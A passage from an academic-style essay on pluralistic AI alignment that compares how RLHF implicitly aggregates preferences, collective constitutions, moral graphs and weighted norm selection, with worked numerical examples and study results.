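A selected norm system could set limits for the other methods, such as which answers are too dangerous to include in an overview and which outlooks nobody may steer the model towards. All three kinds of pluralism need such limits, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open who should set them.

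### The voting rule inside pooled ratings

Most developers align their language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. If the people disagree, this procedure implicitly combines their preferences, as a vote would.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining people's feedback. In its example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count, which gives an option a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A, and ranked pairs elects B. Since Arrow's theorem rules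 out a perfect method, someone has to decide which imperfections to accept.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which rule RLHF already contains. The Borda score of an answer y is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival y′:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y\succ y')\right]$$

The standard reward model predicts people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which was also used in the study of Swiss train travellers. Training is complete when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so answers with higher actual win rates, and therefore higher Borda scores, get higher rewards. This holds exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to score every answer separately.

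Borda favours answers that are widely acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, but adding a near-copy of an answer can change which one wins. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Now add B′, a slightly clumsier wording of B that everyone ranks just below it. A beats each of the other two answers 60% of the time, so its average score is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and B′ every time, so its average score is 0.7 and it wins, although nobody has changed their preference between A and B. Language models often produce near-copies. Norm selection avoids this problem if someone has recorded the near-copies as substitutable.

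*Whose Alignment?* (2026) suggests that RLHF may encode a consensus value system. If so, it is a consensus whose fairness rule the developer never announced. Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit step in which a jury ranks the answers and a stated rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules for a jury whose n members give an answer the utilities j₁ to jₙ. For a chosen number α, the answer's overall score w satisfies

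$$w^{1-\alpha}=\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}$$

At α = 0 the score is the average of the jurors' utilities. It approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1, and the lowest utility as α grows further. Suppose one answer gives three jurors utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.5. The first answer has a higher average (0.63 against 0.5) but a lower geometric mean (0.43 against 0.5). α plays the same role as p in the consensus method, but it applies to each person's overall utility, so a very large α protects the juror whom the answer serves worst. The score still assumes that a utility of 0.5 means the same thing for every person.

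### Constitutions with public input

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses the list to revise and compare answers. These comparisons replace most of the human ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers this more transparent than RLHF, since the public can read and debate the principles. But a constitution is also a way of combining people's views, and at first a few Anthropic employees wrote it.

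Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, gave the task to 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that a constitution cannot bring about. Software sorted the voters by their votes into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. Each statement s then got a score for consensus across the groups:

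$$GAC(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores only 0.38, although about 76% of all voters agree. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so every statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group. That is a much stricter test than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. The test still doesn't protect minorities too small or scattered to form a group of their own.

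About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public version puts more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models on the two constitutions:

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
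| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower | 2 to 3 points higher |

Public input therefore reduced bias without reducing ability. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the model with the public's principles matched the public's political opinions less well, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as the principles on impartiality would suggest. People can want a model that does not express their opinions, so distributional pluralism and public control of a model's rules are separate aims and can conflict.

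### A graph of values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that such principles are too vague to guide a model. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". They also reject averaging people's values, because values depend on context and people learn better ones over time.

Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a chatbot that interviews each participant about a specific question, such as what a model should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what the participant pays attention to when making such choices and records the answer on a "values card". Someone who starts with a slogan may end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. GPT-4 then writes stories in which a person moves from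 one value to another, and participants judge whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. PageRank, an algorithm search engines have used to rank web pages, then ranks the values. A value ranks higher when people judge it wiser than another highly ranked value.

The trial involved 500 Americans, three divisive questions and a median of 15 minutes per person. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. The process also scored higher than a replication of the collective constitution on the researchers' questions about legitimacy.

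The arrows order values within each context, so the graph, much like the ranking methods for norms, needs no exchange rates between values. It also shows where every value came from. But the stories weaken the evidence because the researchers designed them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have endorsed a well-told story rather than the change itself. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they could not say whether people would like such a model's behavior.

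### Selecting a constitution as a norm system

The public constitution lacks a way to handle conflicts between principles, which norm selection could in principle supply. For example, four statements from Huang and colleagues' consultation could serve as candidate norms: be as helpful as possible, give no advice, stay unbiased and state only proven facts, and put the needs of marginalised communities first.

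The procedure would then run as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Score each principle under each value. If helping as much as possible gets 0.9 under care and not doing so gets −0.7, the duty to help scores (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.
2. Estimate the stakeholders' weights. Suppose 70% of them give care 0.3 and impartiality 0.7, and the other 30% give care 0.8 and impartiality 0.2.
3. Combine the weights. With p = 2 the consensus is the mean, 0.45 for care and 0.55 for impartiality.
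4. Record the conflicts. Being as helpful as possible excludes giving no advice, and staying unbiased excludes putting some communities first.
5. Select the compatible set with the highest total.

| Principle | Care | Impartiality | Score for the 70% | Score for the 30% | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful as possible | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Give no advice | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
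| Stay unbiased | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Marginalised communities first | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.06 |

The consensus selects helpfulness and impartiality. Any weight on care between about 0.22 and 0.68 gives the same result, so the choice of p makes no difference here. The minority would choose helpfulness and marginalised communities, which total 1.00 by its own weights, compared with 0.74 for the consensus choice. A developer could therefore keep helpfulness as a rule for everyone and let users steer the model on the other issue.

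Researchers have tried parts of this procedure separately. Huang and colleagues collected candidate statements, merged duplicates by hand and trained a model on the result. Other studies have estimated people's weights, and solvers handle thousands of norms. But participants in the constitution experiment only voted on whole statements. Nobody scored the statements on separate values, and the researchers included each one without regard to the others, which left any trade-offs to the model. Checking all 275 statements for conflicts would mean comparing 37,675 pairs, which is tedious but feasible if software suggests likely conflicts.

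The scoring step is worth the effort only if it does something that voting cannot. In the European adoption example, the weighted sum was little more than the average answer, and the same could happen here. Value scores would be useful for explaining a choice or for judging a new principle without another vote.

### Where the mapping breaks

Most constitutional principles lack both the condition and the action that a norm has. The scoring formula cannot be applied to "always do the right thing", another statement from the consultation, because the statement names no specific action that could be skipped. Rewriting it as a rule for particular situations would help, but each rewrite would also settle part of what people disagree about. *C3AI* (2025) cites evidence that a few general principles are enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones are better for steering its behaviour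 in detail.

Conflicts between principles are also less absolute than conflicts between laws. Honesty and kindness conflict in some conversations but agree in most, so a constraint that allows only one of them would discard a good principle. Constitutional AI can tolerate both because the program repeatedly draws a principle from the list and has the model revise its answer to fit. Conflicting principles then produce something like a compromise, in which a principle that appears twice counts for more. Soundness would be a better test if every principle included its context, as the arrows in the moral graph do.

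A trained model may also fail to follow its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model did, and *C3AI* reported in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. Checking only a model's answers may not be enough to tell. In one domain that *Whose Alignment?* examined, models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's policy.

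Finally, principles interact. The public constitution's stress on objectivity seems to have made the model more willing to explain that the moon landing was real and less willing to answer political questions. Someone who scored each principle separately would probably have missed at least one of these effects. Shapley values could divide the joint effect among the principles, but they require a trained model for every combination of principles, which is 16 models for four principles and far too many to train for 95.

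Scoring trained models instead of principles would avoid several of these problems. A developer could train models on a few candidate constitutions, score each model on every value, and discard any model that another beats on all of them. This resembles what Sorensen and colleagues call a multi-objective benchmark, which reports each score separately so that people can apply their own trade-offs. The scores would reflect how principles interact and whether models follow them, but the developer could compare only a few constitutions.

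### Are the advantages worth having?

Compared with pooled ratings, the methods in the earlier sections make values explicit, let people inspect the trade-offs, and require somebody to state a fairness rule. This helps when people dispute a decision, because a critic can point to the weight or the value of p that produced it. However, Halpern and colleagues note that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally. Pooled ratings use that ability because they ask people to judge concrete answers rather than to list values and weights.

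The obvious objection to using these methods to align language models is that the examples are small, while a language model has to answer questions on every subject. The airport has seven candidate norms, the civility game has three, and most of the examples have between two and five values. Designers also invented many of the numbers in these examples. Osman wrote in 2025 that work on combining individual value systems was only starting to gain traction.

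The best reply so far comes from medicine. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, asked people to compare possible results of the American system for allocating donor hearts, such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. About 40 questions per person were enough to estimate how much weight each person gave to these results. The researchers combined the weights and used a program to search for the allocation policy that scored best under them. That policy achieved 95% of what a planner with perfect hindsight could have, while the current policy achieved 66%.

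This shows that stakeholders can supply the weights used to guide a serious decision. The comparison somewhat favours the new policy, because the researchers optimised it for the same weights they then used to score both policies. They also chose the list of objectives, so they still influenced the result, through the list instead of the weights. The method may be harder to apply to chatbots, because the effects of their advice are harder to count than deaths on a waiting list.

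The study also supports the use of weighted sums. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's preferences can take any form in which more of an objective is never worse, finding the best result for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Weights keep the task manageable. They also predicted participants' answers at least as well as language models that had read the participants' explanations. These results don't answer people who think values are incommensurable, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that benchmarks built on trade-offs are incompatible with that view. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) even treats incommensurability as the reason for pluralistic alignment. Better weights also don't answer the objection that rights require hard constraints whatever the weights are.

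Estimation would be harder with more values, but probably still possible. The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of values, so 85 values would be too many for one sitting. The moral graph covered 85 values by asking each person about a single question and a few comparisons. A developer could likewise estimate a short list of weights for each context.

None of the methods determines who counts as a stakeholder. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Like Klingefjord and colleagues, they asked only Americans, although people all over the world use such models. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing participants at random, as for a citizens' assembly, or letting people elect or appoint representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. Defenders of the formal methods can reply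 that every procedure has this problem, and that an explicit list of participants and their influence at least lets outsiders see who is missing. In ordinary RLHF, the participants are mostly paid raters, and the model's users rarely learn who they were.
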